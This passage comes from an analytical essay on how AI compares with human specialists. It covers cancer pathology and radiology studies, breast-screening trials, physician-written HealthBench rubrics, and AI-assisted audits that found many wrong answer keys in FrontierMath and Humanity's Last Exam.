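However, the AI would have looked slightly worse than a second pathologist if either set of human grades had been the reference standard. The specialist's grades differed from the original pathologists' by 0.84 grade groups on average, while the AI's differed from the specialist's by 0.92 and from the original pathologists' by 1.1. The most common disagreement was over men whom the pathologists put in group 5 and the AI put in group 4.

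Two other biopsy studies don't settle whether AI or pathologists predict outcomes better. In *AI Model for Prostate Biopsies Predicts Cancer Survival* (Sandeman, Blom and colleagues, 2022), an AI's grades predicted recurrence after surgery about as well as those of 15 Helsinki pathologists, but only 126 men had surgery and few relapsed during the short follow-up. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) took a system trained only on pathologists' grades and tested it on old Swedish biopsies. Among 965 men, those the system put in the top grade group were roughly five to seven times as likely to die of prostate cancer, at any given time, as those in the lowest. The study had no comparable pathologist's grade for each man, so it could not compare the two.

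It did reveal some of the AI's mistakes. All the men had prostate cancer, but the AI called the biopsies of 58 of them benign, and 18 of those men died of the disease. Ji and colleagues think these 58 cases probably include cancers that the AI missed. The study deliberately included many men who had died, so the death rate here isn't what a clinic would see.

### How the choice of cases can favor one side

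A comparison is unfair if the way researchers choose the cases favors one side, even when the reference standard is independent. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence*, tested ITS100, a commercial system that reads ultrasound images of thyroid lumps, on scans from 2021 to 2023. The reference standard was laboratory examination of cells from a needle biopsy or of tissue removed in surgery.

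The AI recognized 96 of 118 benign nodules (81%), compared with 55% for senior radiologists and 40% for junior ones. The study also reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It was 0.88 for the AI, 0.63 for the seniors and 0.43 for the juniors, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The likely reason is that every nodule in the study had already looked suspicious to a radiologist, who sent the patient for a biopsy. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each judge 80% of benign nodules correctly and make independent errors. Out of 1,000 benign nodules, the radiologist wrongly sends 200 for biopsy. In a study of only biopsied nodules, the radiologist will have been right about none of those 200 and the AI will be right about roughly 160, although the two are equally accurate. A second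 radiologist, misled by many of the same features as the first, will score in between.

The 21 radiologists in the comparison were in roughly the same position as that second radiologist. They also judged only 30 still images, with no other information, while ITS100 is designed to read video. The study is better evidence for using the AI as a check after a radiologist has raised a suspicion. On a larger set of 4,572 biopsied nodules, following the AI would have spared 2,719 of the 3,134 patients with benign nodules a biopsy, but it would also have missed 123 of 1,438 cancers.

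*An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues, 2023), a study based in Moscow, compared 204 radiologists from 11 countries with eight commercial AI systems. The radiologists had an overall AUC of 0.96 and the AI systems 0.87, but the choice of cases probably favored the radiologists. The radiologists read the cases in late 2020, and the systems probably date from about then.

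| Images | Reference standard | AUC, radiologists | AUC, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Mainly the consensus of two experts | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Chest fluorography (a screening X-ray) | Mainly the consensus of two experts | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Mammogram | Biopsy or a clear follow-up mammogram | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The gap on ordinary chest X-rays was not statistically significant. The mammogram result is the most interesting because its reference standard did not rest on readers' opinions alone. However, a mammogram counted as diseased only if radiologists had rated it suspicious and a biopsy then confirmed cancer, and as healthy only if its rating and the follow-up were both clear. These rules appear to exclude cancers that radiologists missed and false alarms they raised, which are the cases where an AI could have outperformed them.

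The scores also describe groups of radiologists rather than individuals. For each image, the team took the median of the radiologists' ratings, usually from at least five people, and compared it with the average of two to four AI systems. Pooling reduces noise, and there were more radiologists than AI systems to pool. Even so, the pooled ratings of the least experienced radiologists were only about level with the AI. The study is good evidence that a group of experienced radiologists was better than the commercial systems of the time, even if the rules for choosing mammograms exaggerated the gap.

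### Fractures in children with brittle bones

Radiologists also did better in a study of a rare disease, though this one had no outcome to check them against. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested a commercial fracture detector on 336 X-rays of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones break easily. The reference standard was the consensus of two pediatric radiologists. They knew why each child had come in and could look at earlier X-rays, which the seven radiologists being tested could not. This made the standard better than an ordinary second reading, but the AI was still marked wrong if it found a fracture that both experts had missed.

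The average radiologist interpreted 83% of examinations correctly, and the AI 75%. In 86 cases, at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. In 52 of those 76 cases, the AI had missed a fracture.

A majority of five or more should usually beat a single reader, so the 88% success rate mostly reflects the size of the majority. If the readers had erred independently at the study's average accuracies per fracture (76% for a radiologist and 65% for the AI), such a majority would have been wrong in only about 2 of the 86 cases. It was wrong in 10, which suggests that the radiologists shared some errors or that the two experts made some mistakes.

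The radiologists used version 1.26 of the AI in the study's second round in 2023, and its developer had not trained it specifically on brittle bones. In an earlier test on other children, the same product had detected 94% of fractures with few false alarms. A model can be better than doctors on common cases and worse on rare ones, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to whether to trust it or a doctor about an unusual patient. Even this weaker AI seemed to help the radiologists. When they read the X-rays again with its output in view, the share of examinations they got right rose to 91%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since no group did the second reading without the AI.

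### Breast screening

A randomized trial can compare two ways of reading images without anyone choosing suitable cases. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening program to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

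The AI therefore replaced the second reader for most women and helped the remaining reader by marking suspicious areas on the images. It never cleared a woman by itself. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that the new method found 29% more cancers without raising the false-positive rate, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. That cut implies that nearly nine in ten women had only one human reader.

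The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screen that found nothing and before the next one is due. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, or about 82 and 93 women. The trial established that the AI group did not do worse by more than a margin set in advance, but not that it did better. It also did not measure how the AI would perform alone. Counting interval cancers takes about two years, so the AI behind these January 2026 results dates from early 2024 at the latest.

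In a newer trial, AI selected women for an extra scan instead of sharing the reading of mammograms. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes results published in December from women whose mammograms had looked normal but whom an AI rated as high-risk. Those who then had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of what the trial calls "early detection failure". The trial tested the benefit of the extra scan, so it doesn't compare the AI's accuracy with a radiologist's. *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (CNA, 2026) reports that a much larger English trial of AI in breast screening began in November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

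### The limits of outcome labels

Outcome labels take years to collect. Wulczyn and colleagues followed their patients for a median of 13 years, so testing a current model against patient deaths requires old slides. Because stains fade and laboratory methods change, a model may do badly on old slides for reasons unrelated to its grading skill. In the study by Ji and colleagues, the main system agreed with a pathologist about equally well on slides from 1998 and from 2015, but two systems built on general-purpose pathology models did worse on the older slides.

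Researchers can save time by using an earlier outcome, such as a rise in the blood protein that signals returning prostate cancer, but that outcome may be a poor substitute for the one that matters. In the radiotherapy trial, the AI's grades tracked recurrence but not metastasis.

Because treatment changes outcomes, it can distort a comparison between a doctor whose grades guided treatment and an AI whose grades nobody saw. Suppose 200 men have equally dangerous cancers, which would kill 20% of them without further treatment. The pathologist rates 100 of them high-risk, and they receive radiotherapy that halves their death rate. The AI rates only the other 100 high-risk, and they receive no further treatment. Ten men die in the pathologist's high-risk group and 20 die in the AI's, so the AI seems to have found the more dangerous cancers, even though the cancers in both groups were equally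 dangerous.

Wulczyn and colleagues studied surgically removed prostates partly for this reason, because men's treatments differ more after a biopsy than after surgery. The AI's lead was unchanged among the 1,327 men with no known further treatment (0.85 against 0.77). Treatment probably doesn't explain much of the lead, although the records covered only treatment at the hospital that did the surgery. Fernandez-Mateos and colleagues reduced the problem by studying only men who had received the same type of treatment.

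Many patients never get the test that would show whether they have cancer. If a radiologist judges a thyroid nodule harmless, nobody biopsies it, so nobody learns whether it was a cancer that an AI would have caught. The most thorough check on a prostate scan is to slice the whole prostate after surgery and match the slices to the scan. *Advantage of whole-mount histopathology in prostate cancer* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a model that, by this standard, detected 18% of the lesions that radiologists had missed. But this check is only possible for men whose cancers seemed to need surgery, and a model's accuracy on them may not hold for everyone else.

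Even a biopsy can be wrong, because the needle may miss the tumor or the person reading the cells may make a mistake. In the thyroid study, 28 of the 3,106 nodules with benign needle results ended up classified as malignant. A reader who detects more thyroid cancers is more accurate when judged against biopsy but may not save more lives, because many of these cancers grow so slowly that finding them does the patient little good. Death records can also be wrong, because a doctor has to decide the cause. In the Graz study, 657 of all 2,807 men died, 134 of them from prostate cancer according to their death certificates.

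Some researchers would use outcomes to train models as well as to test them. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* argues that a model trained directly on slides and long-term follow-up could use information that the Gleason system ignores. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* describes a system of four risk groups, developed with AI using data from 2,647 men followed for at least ten years after surgery. The system predicted outcomes better than the current five grade groups. A model trained on outcomes doesn't have to inherit the beliefs that pathologists share, but it may learn to treat some dangerous-looking cancers as fairly safe because doctors recognized and treated them.

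## Physicians writing and grading medical answers

Biopsies and death certificates can settle a disagreement about a cancer image, but nothing comparable shows whether a chatbot gave a patient good advice. An answer key is little help, because two good replies to the same message may have hardly a sentence in common. Developers instead ask physicians to list what a good reply should contain, then score models against that rubric. For HealthBench, the best-known test of this kind, physicians also wrote their own replies, edited models' replies and judged whether replies met the criteria, so we can compare physicians with models at each task.

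### How HealthBench scores a reply

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message for the model to answer. Most of the conversations are synthetic, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

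Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe things a reply should not do. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. A grader decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion. OpenAI used its own model GPT-4.1 as the grader. The reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

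Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public re-implementation, gives an example of the scoring. A woman with diabetes who fears needles asks what she should know before starting insulin. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why people need insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for sending her to her doctor about doses, for a maximum of 22. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. An accurate reply that only explains the need for insulin and refers her to her doctor scores 9/22, or 0.41. A reply that covers all four points but invents a clinical fact scores 14/22, or 0.64.

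### Physicians' replies and physicians' edits

OpenAI had physicians answer HealthBench conversations alone and with models' replies to work from.

| Who wrote the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 0.13 |
| Physicians with replies from September 2024 models (GPT-4o and o1-preview) | 0.31 |
| Physicians with replies from April 2025 models (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.48 |
| The April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

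The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the physicians' edits improved the 2024 models' replies. Their edited versions of the April 2025 models' replies scored no higher than the originals.

The score of 0.13 for physicians alone is suspiciously low. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model, scores 0.16 on the full benchmark, yet few people would prefer its advice to a doctor's. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. The criteria also favor thoroughness, since 39% concern completeness and 33% accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues scored the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. These summaries averaged 283 words and earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness. A physician who answers in a few correct sentences would also lose points for completeness,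 so the 0.13 probably reflects the format more than medical knowledge.

The editing result is harder to attribute to format, because the editors started with replies that were already long and detailed, and could have kept everything and added whatever was missing. Models have also improved since then. OpenAI later reported a score of 0.67 for GPT-5, compared with 0.60 for o3.

### Deciding whether a reply meets a criterion

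OpenAI also had physicians do the grader's job, using 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which had only two graders. Two physicians agreed about 78% of the time. Since they judged a criterion met in 77% of cases, chance alone would produce 65% agreement, so kappa is just under 0.4. If each case has a correct answer, the typical physician is at most about 88% accurate, because agreement is at least the square of accuracy.

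Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information they needed, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medicine itself seems to matter little, since they disagreed on 13.4% of those cases. OpenAI could presumably reduce the disagreement by writing fuller conversations, but probably not by much, because ambiguous or missing information explains only about 3% of the variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the rest is individual inconsistency.

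Researchers usually compare graders on this task by macro F1, because high raw agreement is too easy to achieve when most criteria are met. Suppose two graders judge the same cases. Let *b* be the number that both call "met", *n* the number that both call "not met", and *d* the number on which they disagree. The F1 score is 2*b*/(2*b* + *d*) for "met" and 2*n*/(2*n* + *d*) for "not met", and macro F1 is the average of the two. A grader who calls everything "met" would agree with a physician on 77 of 100 cases, but the F1 scores would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which average to 0.44. Two typical physicians might agree on 78 of 100 cases, 66 of them "met" and 12 "not met", which gives a macro F1 of 0.69.

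On a sample of 3,000 judgments, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another, with macro F1 scores of 0.707 and 0.681. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, a freely downloadable model, on a different task, comparing two replies to the same patient case. On which reply was safer, kappa was 0.311 between the model and clinicians, about the same as the 0.306 between clinicians.

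A third study, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), reports a bigger gap. It adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and tested nine model graders, which scored between 0.795 and 0.851, while the physicians scored 0.756. However, it scored the models against labels on which a panel had already settled the physicians' disagreements, and scored the physicians only against each other. Settled labels contain less noise, so any competent grader would match them more often. The study therefore doesn't show that the models graded better than the physicians.

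### Why agreement with physicians is not the same as being right

A model grader, like Goldberg's formulas, can be more consistent than the physicians it agrees with and still repeat the errors they share. Rubrics can also introduce errors, because a criterion may be mistaken even when every grader correctly judges that a reply meets it.

Hisada and colleagues found several such criteria. One deducted 8 points for first-aid instructions that a patient should receive. Another rubric awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and also deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. More than a third of the problems the team corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rather than from translation or differences between countries. *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark built from clinical guidelines, criticizes HealthBench for giving no rationale for its weights and no formal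 link to medical evidence.

A criterion can also be right in one country and wrong in another. In a conversation about chest pain, the directly translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 replies from 18 models met that criterion. After the team changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the same replies met it.

Even a rubric with no mistakes covers only what its author thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters using o3's replies to 500 HealthBench questions. A second model added one error of a chosen kind to each reply, such as a wrong dose or a missed danger, and left the rest unchanged. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

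Farrow and colleagues then scored both versions of each reply with the physicians' rubric. The most common result was a tie. Counting each tie as half a win, the original won 59.9% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the rubric made no distinction between the versions. Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, although the reviewers agreed that these errors mattered. A physician writing criteria can foresee that a reply might tell someone with chest pain to wait, but can't foresee which of a dozen numbers it might get wrong.

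Checking each claim against web searches worked better for finding the planted errors, flagging about 78% of them in a sample of tied pairs. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original replies. Nobody had verified those replies, so some of these flags may have been correct.

These results weaken the conclusion we can draw from the editing experiment. A physician who corrected a dangerous dose in one of o3's replies might have gained no points. The scores of 0.48 and 0.49 show that the edits did not help the replies meet more of the criteria, but they don't show whether the edits made the replies safer.

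### Specialists with unlimited time

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians instead of patients. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), describes a stronger human comparison than the first version had. OpenAI gave each task to a physician in a relevant specialty, with no time limit and with access to the internet and medical databases, but not AI.

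The physicians scored 43.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that adds tools such as medical search. Other companies' models scored lower than GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists 47.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for xAI's Grok 4.2. All these companies have since released newer models.

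The table breaks the scores down by type of task, using the task counts in Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*.

| Type of task | Tasks | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 236 | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 142 | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 147 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

Writing and documentation make up 27% of the tasks but account for more than half of the product's 15-point lead over physicians. GPT-5.4 alone was roughly level with the physicians on this work, so much of the lead may come from how the product formats documents. The advantage in advice on care is smaller but matters more for judging who gives better medical answers, and GPT-5.4 had it without the extra tools.

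The choice of tasks should, if anything, have favored the physicians. About a third of the tasks came from physicians who were deliberately trying to make the models fail, and OpenAI overrepresented difficult tasks by a factor of about 3.5. On difficult tasks from ordinary use, ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians were statistically tied. But the difficulty ratings reflected how OpenAI's models had done, which biases the comparison against the model, as the choice of thyroid nodules did against radiologists. The tie therefore doesn't show that physicians catch up on harder medicine.

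### Long replies and a shared origin

Critics object that rubrics reward long replies, since every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained an open model on medical material and raised its HealthBench score from 39.4% to 49.3%. After they adjusted for length, the score rose only from 35.7% to 40.3%, so more than half of the improvement came from longer replies. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a length adjustment changed the ranking of models on the hardest HealthBench conversations. By contrast, *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports correlations of at most 0.08 between a reply's length and its score. But the average reply length in that study ranged only from 1,157 to 1,700 characters across methods, so the result is weak evidence about much longer replies.

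HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, but the physicians still scored lower than AI. The penalty discourages padding, but longer answers can still earn points by covering more. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, whose company sells a medical AI system, cut the system's average reply from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. That should have reduced the penalty by nearly 5 points, but the score rose by only 1, which suggests that the shorter replies met fewer criteria. A physician who writes 800 characters gets no credit for staying well under the limit and still loses points for whatever they leave out.

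Another objection is that OpenAI built HealthBench, supplied the grader and made the model that ranked first. Its models may share a style with its grader, and its staff knew the test better than anyone else. A reviewer called this "epistemic circularity" in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for a *Nature Medicine* paper that used the benchmark to compare general-purpose models with specialized clinical tools.

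In response, the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three graders from different companies. They also had 12 physicians rate replies to 100 real questions from clinicians, without knowing which system had written each reply. On a four-point scale, the general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 3.62, 3.54 and 3.52, and the two clinical tools averaged 3.24 and 3.17. The general-purpose models kept their lead over the tools, but OpenAI's model had no advantage over its rivals. The reviewer still thought the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence and HealthBench a supplement, which seems right. But none of the rated replies came from a physician, so the test can't confirm that models write better answers than doctors.

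Hisada and colleagues provide more recent evidence against a built-in advantage for OpenAI's models on HealthBench. Their main grader was a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the directly translated HealthBench conversations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.556 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.497, and the gap was similar after physicians had revised the criteria. The test was small, with only 79 conversations, but it shows that OpenAI's models don't always win on the benchmark OpenAI created.

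Many HealthBench Professional tasks began as a physician's conversation with ChatGPT for Clinicians, and the same physician then wrote the rubric. If the physician had just read the model's reply, it may have shifted their idea of a good answer toward the kind the model gives. Using a different grader would not remove any such effect from the rubric.

### Writing, editing and setting criteria

Of the physician's three roles, models have most clearly taken over writing. By April 2026, two companies' general-purpose models scored above specialists who had unlimited time, and a third company's matched them. These scores measure the coverage of written replies, not skill at examining a patient or deciding what to do over several visits. The evidence on editing supports a narrower claim, that since April 2025 physicians' edits have not been shown to raise a leading model's rubric score. Physicians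 may still catch errors that the rubric misses, but finding out would take a test that scores those errors directly.

HealthBench cannot show that models have overtaken physicians at setting criteria, because it treats the physicians' criteria as correct. Some of those criteria state medical facts, while others reflect judgments about what matters most in a reply, and those judgments may have no single right answer. Writing criteria has also become more important, because developers now train models to score well on rubrics and pay experts to write them. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which such training made replies more complete but less factual.

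Models can already do much of the drafting. Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 adapt HealthBench's criteria to Japanese medicine and asked specialists to review the results. They accepted 81% of the model's criteria unchanged and rewrote only 4% from scratch. Two other physicians later flagged problems in 5.0% of the accepted drafts and 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites. However, there were only 45 rewrites, probably of the harder items. The model was also revising criteria that physicians had already written, which is easier than deciding what a rubric should cover.

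Hisada and colleagues argue that physicians are still needed to split criteria, delete unsuitable ones and change the points. But they had told the model not to do any of these things, so the study doesn't show whether the model could have done them well.

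## Expert answer keys that AI helped to correct

Unlike a medical rubric, which mixes facts with judgments about what matters, a well-posed problem in mathematics or physics has one right answer, so a calculation can show when a specialist's answer is wrong. In 2025 and 2026, several groups used AI models to look for mistakes in specialists' answer keys and found far more than earlier human checks had suggested.

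### FrontierMath

The research organization Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark to be too hard for the models of the time. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes how more than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems that take specialists hours or days. A computer can check each answer, which is often a very large number, and the chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics is less than 1%. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for errors and ambiguities. Epoch AI then ran second reviews on a random sample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

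Later evidence suggested that this figure was too low. An online essay, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, reports that the first public sample problem contained a formula that made no sense. The essay's author spotted the error in five minutes, though the problem had been public for four months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the organization fixed another public problem in January 2026 because its statement was wrong. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but the answer key was for a different question.

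That spring Epoch AI used AI models to help review the whole set, which by then had 350 problems in four tiers of difficulty. On May 11 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but waited for people to check them thoroughly before releasing new scores. Epoch AI released the corrected version on June 12 and listed the changes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

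| Tier | Problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

A third of 350 is about 117, and the final count was 147, so roughly 30 of the faulty problems were not among the flags announced in May. Further AI checks or the human reviewers must have found them.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Mathematicians often make small omissions, even in their best work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated 50 theorems from one of the field's leading journals into a language that computers can check. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of them. They also found that 7 papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem as stated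 was false. Human readers fill in such gaps without noticing, but in a test with one exact answer, the same gap can make the answer key wrong.

Some of the difference between 1 in 20 and 42% may be because Epoch AI added many problems after the 2024 sample. But the AI models checking the answers had also improved, and by 2026 a model's disagreement with the key was a good reason to recheck it. When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, none of the six models tested could solve more than 2% of it, so a disagreement was almost no evidence that the key was wrong.

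### Scores, rankings and the ceiling

Every model's score rose on the corrected set, and the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led at release with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

We would expect both results. A model won't match a wrong twelve-digit answer by luck, as it could on a yes/no task. Its score on such problems is therefore close to its true accuracy multiplied by the share of problems that are sound. All the scores shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

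If every error had made the answer in the key wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on the old FrontierMath and 62% on the old Tier 4. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a Google system got 23 of 48 problems right according to the old Tier 4 key, which was then a record. That score of 48% may have been more than three-quarters of the highest possible score. By the same reasoning, a model with a true accuracy of 88% would have scored about 55% on the old Tier 4.

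A score of 90% on the old set would have suggested that a model had seen the answer key, since that is the most likely way to reproduce so many wrong answers. This was a real possibility with FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for most of the early problems and had access to nearly all their solutions. But the record score was 48%, well under the ceiling, which is consistent with models solving the problems. The ceiling is only approximate, because a solver can sometimes work out what a flawed problem was meant to ask. The mathematician who wrote the nonsensical sample problem had heard that models did this and got approximately correct answers.

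### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions from experts in subjects ranging from mathematics to the humanities. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all of them. Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several AI models then attempted the question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. In-house experts made the final decision. If a question seemed repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and an in-house expert chose one or combined them.

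Only 668 questions survived unchanged. The team revised 1,143 and left 689 as "uncertain" because it lacked the expertise or sources to settle them. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring, so fewer than 46% of the answers were found to be wrong. Most of the answers that did need changing were simply incorrect. One question asked how often a language model will accept text drafted by an identical copy of itself. The key put the rate below 1 because the two copies may run their calculations through different routines that give slightly different numbers, but the algorithm's acceptance rate is exactly 1.

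Zhai and colleagues report that the corrections raised scores by 7 to 10 percentage points on the whole exam, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose statement or answer had been wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33% to 43% overall and from 14% to 52% on the faulty questions. As with FrontierMath, the models' ranking on the full exam hardly changed. The models' stated confidence also turned out to be more accurate than it had seemed, because many confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct.

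All of the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and would benefit if a well-known test were shown to have understated their performance. There is little sign that the researchers favored Qwen, though. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than GPT-5.2 (10.0) or the rival Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 (11.5).

Outside audits also found many errors. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. In the Yale-led study *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 physics questions without images. The grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Physicists reviewed those 98 and attributed the failures to the question or its answer key in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in 8.

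In one of the 86, the key gave a negative number for (1 − cos *x*)/(1 − cos *y*), where *x* and *y* are angles between stars. Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct, and the key's author had made an arithmetic error in the last line.

Comparing the two audits suggests that many of the "uncertain" questions in *HLE-Verified* are faulty. Zhai and colleagues left about two-thirds of the suspect physics questions unresolved, while the Yale team, whose physicists reviewed questions in their own areas, reached a verdict on every one.

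GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions rose from 47% to 79% after the audit, but this increase is not independent evidence that the audit was right. The team removed the 86 faulty questions instead of repairing them. If the model had scored zero on all 86, removing them would alone have raised its score to 82%. The reliability of the new score therefore depends on the physicists' verdicts.

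### Why errors collect where models and keys disagree

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, and that no model can get an answer by guessing. A model that solves half of the 950 sound questions fails 475 of them, plus the 50 with wrong keys, so wrong keys account for about 10% of its apparent failures. That share rises to 51% for a model that solves 95% of the sound questions, and to 84% for one that solves 99%, because the model makes fewer mistakes while the number of errors in the key stays the same. Guo's study of ImageNet found the same pattern among photographs that every classifier got "wrong".

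Some mathematics tests also keep only questions that models tend to fail, the practice Guo warned about. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians and accepted each one only if at most three of five leading models answered it correctly. A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter almost automatically.

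The Leipzig team then used AI to find such errors. An AI review of the submissions flagged 16 possible problems, and the organizers emailed the authors about them. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organizers removed 3. The authors later corrected 4 more answers after the key was compared with models' solutions. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. The fourth differed from both the old key and the model's answer, so the model's disagreement was useful even though its answer was wrong.

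When models' answers differ from the key, the key is worth checking, but how often the check finds an error depends on the test. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers rechecked every multiple-choice question from a set of statistics exams for which at most one model's answer matched the key. They found two questions with wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other questions were difficult, depended on images or referred to other questions that the models had no access to.

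Wrong labels are also common on easier tasks. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had language models flag suspicious labels in four datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. They estimated that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

One recent physics test seems to have a much sounder key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations supplied by specialists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average of under $3 per problem. After the final runs, an automated analysis found that two problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so the team widened the key to accept each convention the models had used.

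A model could hardly score 98% if the key had even a few errors, because two separate miscalculations rarely produce the same number. The score is therefore good evidence that both the model and the key are accurate. The evidence is weaker for some problems because their contributors had used AI tools to help solve them.

### Reviewers who have seen the model's answer

People tend to follow AI suggestions, so a reviewer who reads a model's argument may decide too readily that the answer key is wrong. The physicists who checked Humanity's Last Exam saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by AI. No group judged the same questions without this material, so we can't measure its effect directly.

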